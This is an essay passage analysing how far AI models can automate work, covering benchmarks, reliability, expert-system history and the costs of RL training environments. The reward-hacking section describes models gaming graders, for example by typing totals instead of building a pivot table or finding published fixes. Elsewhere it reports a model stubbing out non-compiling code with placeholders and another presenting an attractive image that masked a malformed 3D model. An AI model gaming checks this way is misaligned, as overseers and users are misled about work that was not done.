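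GPT-5 also lost points on GDPval mainly through formatting errors. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. A general instruction to check its pages as images removed the squares, and the round of prompt changes that included this instruction raised its win rate by five points. Results for programming are mixed. Models solve nine in ten of the Rails tasks, but they often fail at programming on the Remote Labor Index, according to Welingelichte Kringen. One likely reason is that the index excludes back-end code and includes things like games and web apps, which have to look right and work for a client as well as pass a test.

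The last possible explanation is how strict the judges are. GDPval graders choose the result they prefer, while Remote Labor Index evaluators decide whether a client would accept the work. A more lenient judge can more than double the pass rate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models, but it turned out to be more lenient than they were on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people judging the same work passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. The 3D model that the picture supposedly came from was malformed, but someone who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied.

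Agents' Last Exam, a set of 122 professional workflows, shows a similar difference. In the copy of the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the top model completes 45.9% of the tasks outright but scores 77.4% with partial credit. Lenient grading can therefore double or triple a low score. But tripling 4% gives 12%, so strict grading explains only part of the gap between 4% and 74%. The kind of output probably explains most of the rest.

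The human evaluators agreed in 94.4% of cases, but this is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because almost all the work they judged failed. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The best model now passes about four in ten projects, so measuring agreement again would be far more informative.

### Reliability and unattended work

All these scores are averages over one or a few attempts. A firm that wants a machine to run a process unsupervised needs to know how often the machine will fail.

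METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, and calls this the model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in one hour, and it can't necessarily work unsupervised for 16 hours. In METR's results of May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about 3 hours.

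The distance between those two numbers says something about higher reliability. The usual curve for such data is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. With h at 16 hours and success at 80% for 3-hour tasks, k is about 0.83, and the curve reaches 99% at just under 4 minutes. Nobody should take the 4 minutes literally, since it stretches the curve a long way beyond the two points that fix it, and the 16 hours is itself a lower bound. But it conveys how quickly the horizon shrinks when the standard rises from "usually" to "almost always".

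Errors add up in a short routine process as well as in a project of 200 tasks. Suppose an insurer handles each claim in 20 steps, from reading the form to sending the payment, and a machine gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, 0.99^20 ≈ 82% of claims are handled correctly. Out of 1,000 claims a day, about 180 go wrong, and someone has to check all 1,000 to find them. At 80% per step, only about 12 of the 1,000 would come out right. To get 99% of claims right, the machine needs 99.95% accuracy at each step, or one error in 2,000.

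Real workflows show the same effect. Signal65, an analyst firm, reports that a model which completes 98.6% of single jobs finishes about 90% of five-step workflows in IT support, the hardest of the five roles tested. Multiplying the single-job rate over five steps would give 93%, and steps that retrieve information account for the remaining shortfall. Across all five roles, Fable 5.1 fails 7 workflows in 100, half as many as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

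Errors are rarely quite independent, and it matters whether they cluster on particular tasks or are scattered across many. On the Rails tasks, Fable 5.1 failed 5 of 63 runs, and three of those failures were on one task that it never solved. An employer can deal with clustered errors by giving that kind of task to a person. Scattered errors are worse. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, which means it got more than a third of them wrong at least once. If every question were equally hard, this would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt, which sounds much better. TestingCatalog reports that Scale Labs found that models given three tries at a software task are two to three times as likely to succeed at least once as to succeed every time.

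METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, few of which take people that long, so it can no longer measure the best models properly. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score most of them, so they are better defined than most of the work in people's jobs. The method also assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. The Center for AI Safety tried the method on the Remote Labor Index but abandoned it because models' success there does not fall as tasks get longer. A 16-hour time horizon therefore describes performance on software and similar work, and can't be generalized to remote work as a whole.

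### What firms have got out of it

If models can do so much specified work, company accounts should show it. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is disappointing, since even a small effect would count, and there are two ways to interpret it.

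One reading is that the technology works but firms are slow to adopt it. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, aircraft and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. Individuals have been quicker to adopt generative AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption at about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It also estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they pay, which firms' profits don't include. Profits can also miss savings that firms pass on to customers. If every translation agency halves its costs, competition may force them all to cut prices, leaving profits where they were.

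On the other reading, the models still can't do enough of the job. Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI, tested this on its own work. In February 2026 one of its researchers tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. The institute then collected 11 tasks from its regular work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged six models by the standards it applies to staff. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that newer models still didn't meet the employee standard. Eleven tasks at one research institute are a small sample, but they include finding the context and using the institute's own tools, which GDPval leaves out. Reluctance to adopt AI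 can't explain these results, because an institute that studies AI can hardly be slow to notice what it can do.

The McKinsey survey doesn't show which reading is right, partly because of its date. Companies that answered by August had mostly built on models from the first half of the year or earlier, when the highest score on the Remote Labor Index was still about 4%. It is too early to know how a model that scores 41% affects profits.

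It also depends on what a firm wants the machine for. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a worker who lets a model try first, reviews the result, and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. If the task takes H hours by hand, the review takes R hours and the model's work is acceptable with probability p, the expected time is

R + (1 − p) × H,

which is less than H whenever p is greater than R/H. For a seven-hour task and a one-hour review, the model only has to succeed more than one time in seven. If a win or tie on GDPval counted as acceptable, which is generous, a 74% success rate would cut seven hours to about 2.8. Firms that have such work and save nothing on it probably are slow.

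The same calculation for the Remote Labor Index shows that this became true of whole projects only recently. At a 2.5% success rate, trying the model first on a 29-hour project saves an average of 43 minutes before subtracting review time, so it was hardly worth doing. At 41.3%, it saves 12 hours before subtracting review time. Running the model is an additional cost. Spending on Fable 5 was capped at $150 a project, while half of the projects had cost the client $200 or less.

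## Writing the rules by hand

Premise 3 is that automating well-defined tasks takes a manageable amount of effort. The oldest way to automate a task is to write down how to do it. This is fairly easy for payroll, because most of the rules are already in tax law. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers extended the method to work that depends on expert judgement, writing programs they called expert systems. The records of these projects give a fairly good idea of how much effort it takes to write knowledge down by hand.

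### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A separate program, the interpreter, applies them to a working memory that describes the case so far. Suppose a computer maker has to turn customers' orders into machines it can build. It might start with three rules.

1. If a drive has no controller, add a controller and connect the drive to it.
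2. If a controller has no slot and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet with two slots.

The interpreter is a short loop, which stays the same whatever the rules are about:

```
repeat:
    find every rule whose conditions match the working memory
    if there are none, stop
    choose the matching rule with the most conditions
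    carry out its action, which changes the working memory
```

If an order consists of one drive and a full cabinet, only rule 1 matches at first, and the program adds a controller. The controller has no slot, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet, and rule 2 then puts the controller into it. On the fourth pass nothing matches and the program stops.

An engineer who looks at the result may object that this controller runs hot and needs a slot with a fan. The programmer adds a fourth rule:

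4. If a controller has no slot, it runs hot, and a cabinet has a free slot with a fan, put the controller in that slot.

Rule 4 has three conditions, so the interpreter applies it instead of rule 2 whenever both match. This makes the method attractive, because the programmer can add an exception without changing the general rule. But suppose the next order has a cabinet with one fan slot and one ordinary slot, and two drives, only the second of which needs a hot controller. The program may place the first drive's controller before it has added the second. If rule 2 puts that controller in the fan slot, rule 4 can no longer match, and rule 2 puts the hot controller in the slot without a fan. The machine then overheats, even though each rule is written as the engineer intended. A fifth rule could reserve fan slots for hot controllers, but it would probably need its own exceptions.

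### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Writing the interpreter is a small part of the work. Someone also has to find out what the experts know, which was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Experts readily describe ordinary cases but leave out exceptions. *The Rule-Based Fortune*, kube-dojo's history of the period, explains that an expert may forget an exception when asked in the abstract but immediately see that a particular cabinet layout is impossible.

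The best-documented case is R1, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) later renamed XCON. DEC let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers so freely that most orders were unique. An order typically listed about 90 components and often lacked something essential. DEC's earlier attempts to automate the checking had failed. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how the program added the missing parts and drew diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine. The program worked much like the loop above and fired about 1,056 rules per order.

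John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work in December 1978 with a few days of tutoring and two manuals. After three person-months he had about 250 rules, which could configure simple orders. He guessed that the program had half the knowledge it needed. He then ran more orders, showed the results to DEC's experts and asked them what was wrong. Each conversation gave him one rule for the fault and several for related situations that the expert now remembered. Five months later the program had about 750 rules. McDermott remarked in *The Formative Years* that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

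The rules also needed facts about 420 components. DEC had no single source for these, and collecting them took another three person-months. Then six experts checked the program's work on 50 real orders. They spent eight hours on the first, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. If all six were present throughout, that makes

6 × (8 + 2 + 48) = 348 hours,

or roughly two months of one person's time. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than the people who did the job normally worked out. McDermott put the whole development at a little under one person-year, which is cheap for a program that could stand in for trained staff.

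### What XCON cost to keep

Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system, because a system that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. DEC kept introducing new products, and the program had to cover them. By November 1983 it had about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions, according to kube-dojo. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day.

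The changes also became harder to make. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor attribute this to rules in large systems usually not specifying their function. A maintainer who meets rule 4 above without its history can see what it does but not why, and so can't tell whether it is safe to delete. DEC eventually designed a new rule language and began rewriting XCON in it. DEC's maintenance group also needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. The company then set up a training programme for maintainers, with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

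XCON still seems to have been well worth the money. The usual estimates are that it saved DEC $25 million a year in the mid-1980s and $40 million a year by the end of the decade. These figures trace back to DEC, which had reasons to advertise its success, but the savings could have been much smaller and still exceeded the cost of maintenance. Even a hundred maintainers at $100,000 each would have cost only $10 million a year.

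DEC could afford this because it had so many orders. The catalogue determined both the number of rules and how often they changed, so nearly all of the cost was fixed. A company with the same catalogue and a hundredth of the orders would have needed almost the same rules, but on the lower estimate it would have saved only about $250,000 a year. That would have paid for two or three people, who would have had to make and test 12 changes a day.

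Factories still face this problem. In *ArduCode*, Canedo, Goyal and colleagues (2019) put engineering, meaning everything done before the system starts running, at about half the total cost of industrial automation. The figure is their own estimate, and the lead author worked for Siemens, which sells such systems. A mass producer pays for the engineering once per product, but a firm that makes every product to a customer's own design has to redo much of it each time.

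### Cyc

Expert systems contained no knowledge outside their subject. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat liked to illustrate this with a program for diagnosing skin diseases that, given a description of his rusty car, diagnosed measles. His remedy was to write down common sense, including facts too obvious to appear in any manual, such as that people carry a full glass upright. He had already built programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb. According to an archival essay on the site neonvagabond.xyz, these made a promising start but stalled once they had exhausted their initial rules, which convinced him that a program first needed a vast stock of common knowledge.

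Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 and estimated two years later that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By his death in 2023, it is usually said to have taken about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These totals are rough because a private company did most of the work. By these figures, the labour was nearly six times his estimate and two-thirds of what Turing's sixty programmers would have needed.

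Each assertion cost less than $7, which is remarkably low, but nobody could say how many would be enough. McDermott could use DEC's catalogue to see roughly what his program had to cover, but no such list exists for common sense. Lenat expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, and this never happened. Cyc did find paying customers, including a hospital that used it to search medical records. The essay still calls the project a failure, which is fair if it is judged by Lenat's own aim of general intelligence.

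Cyc is relevant to premise 3 because many well-defined tasks depend on some common sense. A program that reads customers' complaints has to know that a parcel left in the rain gets wet. If developers had to write down all this knowledge by hand, premise 3 would probably be false for most office work. Cyc doesn't refute premise 1, because common sense is not itself a well-defined task.

### Deep Blue and the Bitter Lesson

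In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second on 480 custom chips, and judged them by about 8,000 features that its designers had built in, partly on grandmasters' advice. The project took about twelve years, starting with a machine that graduate students at Carnegie Mellon began in 1985. The chips could generate only chess moves, and IBM retired the machine after the match. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself.

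Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalized from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that when researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress later slows. Then somebody overtakes them with a general method, either search or learning, that improves with more computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The underlying reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper and people's time doesn't. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years, but a person writes rules no faster.

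Deep Blue searched an enormous number of chess positions and evaluated them using 8,000 handmade features. Sutton counts its win as a victory for search, and he is probably right that search contributed more, but the match doesn't show that the features were unnecessary.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that machine learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in different parts of the work. People design the networks and label the training images. The kind of network that transformed computer vision also has a piece of human knowledge built in, that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks added that computation costs money and uses energy, and that its price might not keep falling as it had. These points limit Sutton's claim but don't refute it, because a designer can use the same assumption about pictures for every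 object, whereas a rule about fan slots applies only to fan slots. Brooks is right, though, that people still have to do some of the work, which adds to the cost.

Sutton was also writing about decades of research. An employer who needs a payroll program by January has no reason to train a network to imitate tax tables that the government publishes. When people know the rules exactly and the rules cover every case, writing them down is still the cheapest method and the easiest to check.

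### Machine translation as a test

Translation is a good test of Sutton's claim, because people spent decades and a lot of money writing its rules by hand. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Its sponsors hoped to solve machine translation within a few years, but companies such as Systran, founded in 1968, spent decades on dictionaries and rules.

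Much of this work applied to only one pair of languages. The European Union's 24 official languages make 24 × 23, or 552, directions of translation. Some researchers tried to translate everything into a neutral intermediate language and out again, which would need only 48 sets of rules. But that language would have to represent every distinction that any of the 24 makes, and its designers faced much the same difficulty as Cyc's.

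Around 1990, researchers at IBM instead had a program estimate which English and French words and phrases correspond, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Google, which had relied on Systran's software, moved to its own statistical system in 2007 and to neural networks in 2016. When people compared translations of simple sentences in Google's own tests, the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than the statistical one. Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at the company, said that it had replaced about 500,000 lines of code with 500. That count excludes the large software library that the 500 lines call on, but Google also used the library for other projects. A single network could soon translate between pairs of languages for which it had seen no direct examples.

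Sutton's claim passes this test. Learned systems produced better translations, and adding a language pair went from taking years of work to taking very little. But the examples they learned from were not free to produce. Canada had paid professional translators for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI, and the researchers got the translations for almost nothing. For languages with little translated text, such as Breton, volunteers kept writing rules long after Google had stopped using them. Most office tasks also lack decades of published examples.

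### When AI writes the code

Until recently, people typed handwritten software themselves. Models now write much of it, which could revive the method if typing was what made it expensive.

The most detailed record is of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Its creator had written it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. In Rust, another language, the compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for faults, and at peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per original line.

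Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Assuming $250,000 each, that is $750,000, four and a half times what the model cost. He says he would never have spent a year on it, so the realistic alternative was to keep fixing crashes one at a time. Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, so his claims call for some caution. A little outside evidence suggests that the result works well enough to ship. The programmer Willison (2026) found a version of Bun that was not yet generally released in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool, which fits Sumner's statement that the tool already runs on the Rust code.

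The comparison with R1 shows where the costs went.

| Part of the programming cost | R1 | Bun's translation |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | days of tutoring, then months of experts' corrections | the existing program, plus a guide to the translation |
| Writing | about 750 rules by hand | $165,000 of model use |
| Checking | six experts on 50 orders | existing tests with over a million checks |
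| Upkeep | half of the rules changed each year | 19 known regressions fixed, 11 rounds of security review, continuous automated testing |

Bun was close to an ideal case. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests could run on either version. Sumner and his colleagues had built both the program and the tests over five years. Even so, Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the process. When he asked for code that compiled, the model replaced functions that didn't compile with empty placeholders, so he had to change the instructions. The tests missed all 19 regressions. One came from a temporary value that cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

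Evidence from many developers suggests that writing code was only a moderate part of the cost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in research that MIT Sloan summarised, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Suppose writing code takes a share c of the work behind each release, AI makes that share 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Then

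1 / (1 − c + c/2.8) = 1.3,

which gives c ≈ 0.36. On that assumption, even free and instant code would raise releases by only about 56%, because the other 64% of the work would remain. This is a rough calculation. The 180% is the top of a range, and some of the extra code may have gone into projects that nobody has released yet. Developers may also find ways to speed up the rest.

*ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes budgeting for such work by dividing the cost into model use, human oversight and infrastructure. El-Ramly has not yet tested this method on real projects, but the figures he collects show how much the cost of model use varies. Ordinary use of Anthropic's coding tool costs about $13 per developer per working day, compared with $15,000 a day for Bun, and the model can process thirty times as much text in one run of a task as in another.

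If DEC were building XCON today, it could use a model to draft the 750 rules in an afternoon. It could also use the model to read the manuals, interview the engineers and suggest exceptions, so it would need fewer specialists to turn answers into rules. Pretraining would already have given the model much of the common sense that Lenat's staff tried to write down. So AI has made it cheaper to specify rules, as well as to type them. But if a new disk controller runs hot, somebody at DEC would still have to measure that and record the result before the model could use it.

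Checking benefits less from this, because few tasks come with a million ready-made tests, and writing new ones means deciding what the right answers are. Six experts would still have to look at the 50 orders, or at least enough of them to trust an automatic check.

Upkeep can be partly automated. For Bun, a program now continuously feeds random input to the parts that read files. When something breaks, a model proposes a correction and a person reviews it. This had led to about 15 corrections by July. The process works because crashes are easy to detect. But if a tax rate changes and nobody updates the payroll program, it will keep running and produce plausible payslips with the wrong amounts.

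## Teaching a general model one skill after another

Instead of having a model write a program for a task, a developer can train the model to do the task directly. Training a model from scratch by rewarding success would be hopeless for most office work. If a spreadsheet job takes 30 actions and the screen offers 50 choices each time, a system acting at random would complete it about once in 50^30, or 10^51, attempts, so the trainer would never see a success to reward.

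Pretraining solves most of this problem. A pretrained language model has processed spreadsheet manuals, users' questions and a lot of ordinary business writing, so it can interpret "revenue by region" and roughly predict where to click. That might be enough to complete the job once in twenty attempts. Further training then only has to raise the success rate.

The developer also pays for pretraining only once and can then add many skills to the pretrained model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its models improved only through later training. According to *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, ChinaTalk's recent account of the market for training data, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 also share a pretrained model.

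### How a model learns a spreadsheet task

In early 2026 Barber and Denain published a study of RL environments in Epoch AI's newsletter, based on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and the startups that supply them. In one of their examples, the environment is a copy of Excel, together with the actions the model can take in it, such as clicking and typing. A task consists of a prompt and a grader. Here the prompt is an instruction to make a pivot table (a summary table) of revenue by region from a supplied file of raw sales. The grader is a program that compares the model's table with a correct one and gives 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

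The model then attempts the task many times, say 64, always from a fresh copy of the file. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. One adds up units sold instead of revenue, and another gets everything right. A common training method gives each attempt the value

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is the attempt's score, m is the average score of the 64 attempts and s is their standard deviation. If 16 attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Then it moves on to other tasks.

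If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, although the developer has paid for all the attempts. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, compared with 6% at a pass rate of 0.1%. A task that the model never solves may also be impossible, perhaps because the sales file is missing, so a careful supplier has a second person solve it without seeing the answer.

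Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. A developer who wants a reliable skill therefore needs a series of tasks, including some that are too hard at first but become useful later. The tasks should also share skills, so that practice on one helps with the next.

A pass or fail grade contains at most one bit of information, so 64 attempts provide at most 64 bits. This is Turing's objection to teaching by reward and punishment alone. Developers address this partly by fine-tuning the model on complete examples of good work, which requires only one good attempt per task and no reliable grader. They can also get the examples from a stronger model. A company whose model makes ugly slides can ask GPT-6 Astra for a few thousand good ones. This costs much less than RL, as ChinaTalk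 points out, but it only copies a skill that another developer has already paid for.

The grader is often harder to build than the environment. A slide deck, unlike a pivot table, has no right answer, so a supplier may hire management consultants and designers to write a list of criteria, which another model then applies. The research firm SemiAnalysis observed in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that RL had worked best where results could be verified, as in mathematics and programming. Barber and Denain describe office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, as a major growth area alongside programming. A program can still check much of this work.

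### What one more task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Each copy is an environment that can be used for hundreds of tasks. If it is used for 300, the simple copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task and the faithful one adds about $1,000.

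Most of the price of a task goes to experts for their time. ForkLog reports that about a fifth of the contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to AI companies, earn over $90 an hour. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, passes about two-thirds of its revenue on to contractors. At those rates, a $200 task pays for an hour and a half of an expert's time, and a $2,000 task pays for about 15 hours. In that time somebody has to invent the task, solve it, write the grader and check that the model can't pass without solving the task.

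The developer also has to pay for the computing. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated this for the near future. They assumed that an attempt would produce 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words), that a million tokens cost $15, which was the price of xAI's Grok 4, and that the developer makes 64 attempts at a task each time and uses the task in five training runs:

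500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 × 5 = $2,400.

They work for Mechanize, which sells RL environments, and they conclude that customers should spend thousands of dollars on each task, so the estimate suits their business. Lower figures are also defensible. Many tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens, and a company doesn't pay its own retail price for computing. If an attempt costs ten cents to a dollar and the developer makes 100 to 1,000 attempts, the total is $10 to $1,000.

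Prices from late 2026 widen the range. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Anthropic charges $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5. At these prices, the same calculation gives $8,000 and $1,600. But *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying for the computing used to serve customers. If that computing costs 15% of the list price, the totals fall to $1,200 and $240.

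The right price depends on what else the company could do with its computers. Erdil and colleagues use the list price because the company could sell the same computing to customers. This is reasonable for a company with more customers than it can serve, as Anthropic describes itself in its filing. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, so any such estimate soon goes out of date. But developers tend to use the savings for longer and harder tasks. The $2,400 is still within the plausible range, and the calculations below use it.

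### What the companies spend

Outside estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. In September 2025, Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* cited a report that Anthropic planned to spend over $1 billion. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by Wing VC, an investor in the field, estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments and expected that to grow three to five times into 2026. Even a fivefold increase from $90 million would bring spending to only $450 million, less than half of the reported plan. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but those figures cover experts as well as environments.

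The figures for suppliers' revenues are a little more solid. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a report based on a financial document that showed Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, with 91% coming from companies that develop large models. In November investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). But Mercor sells much more than environments, including written answers and evaluations, so its total revenue doesn't show how much customers spend on environments. Chinese AI companies reportedly spend half a billion dollars a year with American data suppliers, but EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has estimated separately how much of that buys environments.

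All of these sums are small compared with spending on computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. A billion dollars' worth of environments would equal about 2.5% of that. Anthropic could therefore afford many more environments than it seems to buy, if suppliers could make enough good ones.

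Prices may be rising for some environments and falling for others. Companies pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment, to keep it from competitors. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes, mentions hearsay reports of single environments priced at over $1 million. But ChinaTalk says that environments lose value as models improve, because a developer can eventually have a model build, for example, a slide-making program instead of buying one. Suppliers therefore try to sell each product to as many customers as possible before that happens.

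### Reward hacking and bad tasks

Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task. In the pivot table task, suppose the grader compares only the numbers in the finished table. Out of 64 attempts, the model builds a proper pivot table in three. In a fourth, it works out the totals elsewhere and types them into the cells. All four attempts get a score of 1, so training makes each more likely. If typing the numbers is easier to repeat, it may gradually replace the proper method. The employer finds out next month, when the table doesn't reflect the new sales figures.

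A loose grader therefore does more damage in training, where it teaches a model to cheat, than in a test, where it makes the model look better than it is. The cheating can also be hard to anticipate. Interviewees described models that searched for a published solution, or found the programmers' eventual fix in the later history of a software project. One supplier said making a grader robust took many rounds of revision. Models had become less likely to cheat over the previous year, but customers still treated whether a grader could be cheated as the most important test of quality.

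Poor work is a more ordinary expense. One researcher complained that suppliers often have a model quickly build a copy of a website that is too faulty to use for training. Contractors may have a language model write the tasks they are paid to write themselves. Supervising experts has proved harder than finding them. Forbes Croatia's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* reports that, according to former Mercor employees, a manager hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars. The employees also suspected that North Korean operatives were working for the company under stolen identities, although the suspected operatives' code was apparently excellent.

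How much a developer should pay for quality depends on the cost of computing. If a task costs p to buy and c to train on, and a share q of the tasks is usable, each usable task costs

(p + c) / q.

If half of the $200 tasks and 90% of the $1,200 tasks are usable, and computing costs $2,400 per task, as Mechanize estimates, a usable task costs $5,200 from the cheap supplier and $4,000 from the expensive one. If computing costs only $100 per task, those figures fall to $600 and about $1,440, making the cheap supplier the better choice. Mechanize's advice to buy expensive tasks therefore depends heavily on its estimate of computing costs. The calculation also assumes that unusable tasks do no harm, but those that teach the model to cheat do.

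### When the examples already exist

Suppliers can make programming tasks almost automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the public site GitHub. A model worked out how to install each program. The project kept a change only if it fixed at least one failing test and broke none that had passed. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the proposed changes. In each task, a model gets the program as it was before the change and has to make the tests pass. Other projects have a model insert new mistakes into working programs, which provides a nearly unlimited supply of tasks.

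This works because programmers left behind the corrections and the tests, just as Canada's parliament left behind translated debates. Suppliers pay large sums for other companies' private code because it contains such records. An accounts department also leaves records, but they seldom include an automatic check of whether the accounts were right. For most office tasks, somebody still has to build that check.

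Human labour is becoming a smaller part of the process, though it is hard to say how quickly. According to PYMNTS, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, wrote on the company's blog that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. This comparison makes Mercor seem more automated than it is, because it excludes what the company pays its contractors, who do most of the work and receive most of the revenue.

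### The price of the whole economy

Illustrative arithmetic can show roughly what it would cost to teach a model all the work that people do, and which assumptions matter most. Take the 17,951 O*NET task statements that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored. Assume that a model needs 1,000 training tasks for each statement. At $200 to $2,000 for the task and $2,400 for computing, each training task costs $2,600 to $4,400. The total is then

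17,951 × 1,000 × $2,600 ≈ $47 billion

at the lower price and about $79 billion at the higher one.

The figure of 1,000 is a guess, but it isn't absurd. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. An average occupation in O*NET has about 20 task statements, so if programming were an average occupation, DeepSeek would have used roughly 1,200 training tasks per statement. The model was still far from a complete programmer, so the number needed could be much higher.

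Environments add little to the total, since a separate $300,000 copy for every statement would cost $5.4 billion. Leaving out the 44% of statements that involve physical work reduces the total to between $26 billion and $44 billion. Several companies could afford that. At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend $47 billion to $79 billion on computing in one to two years.

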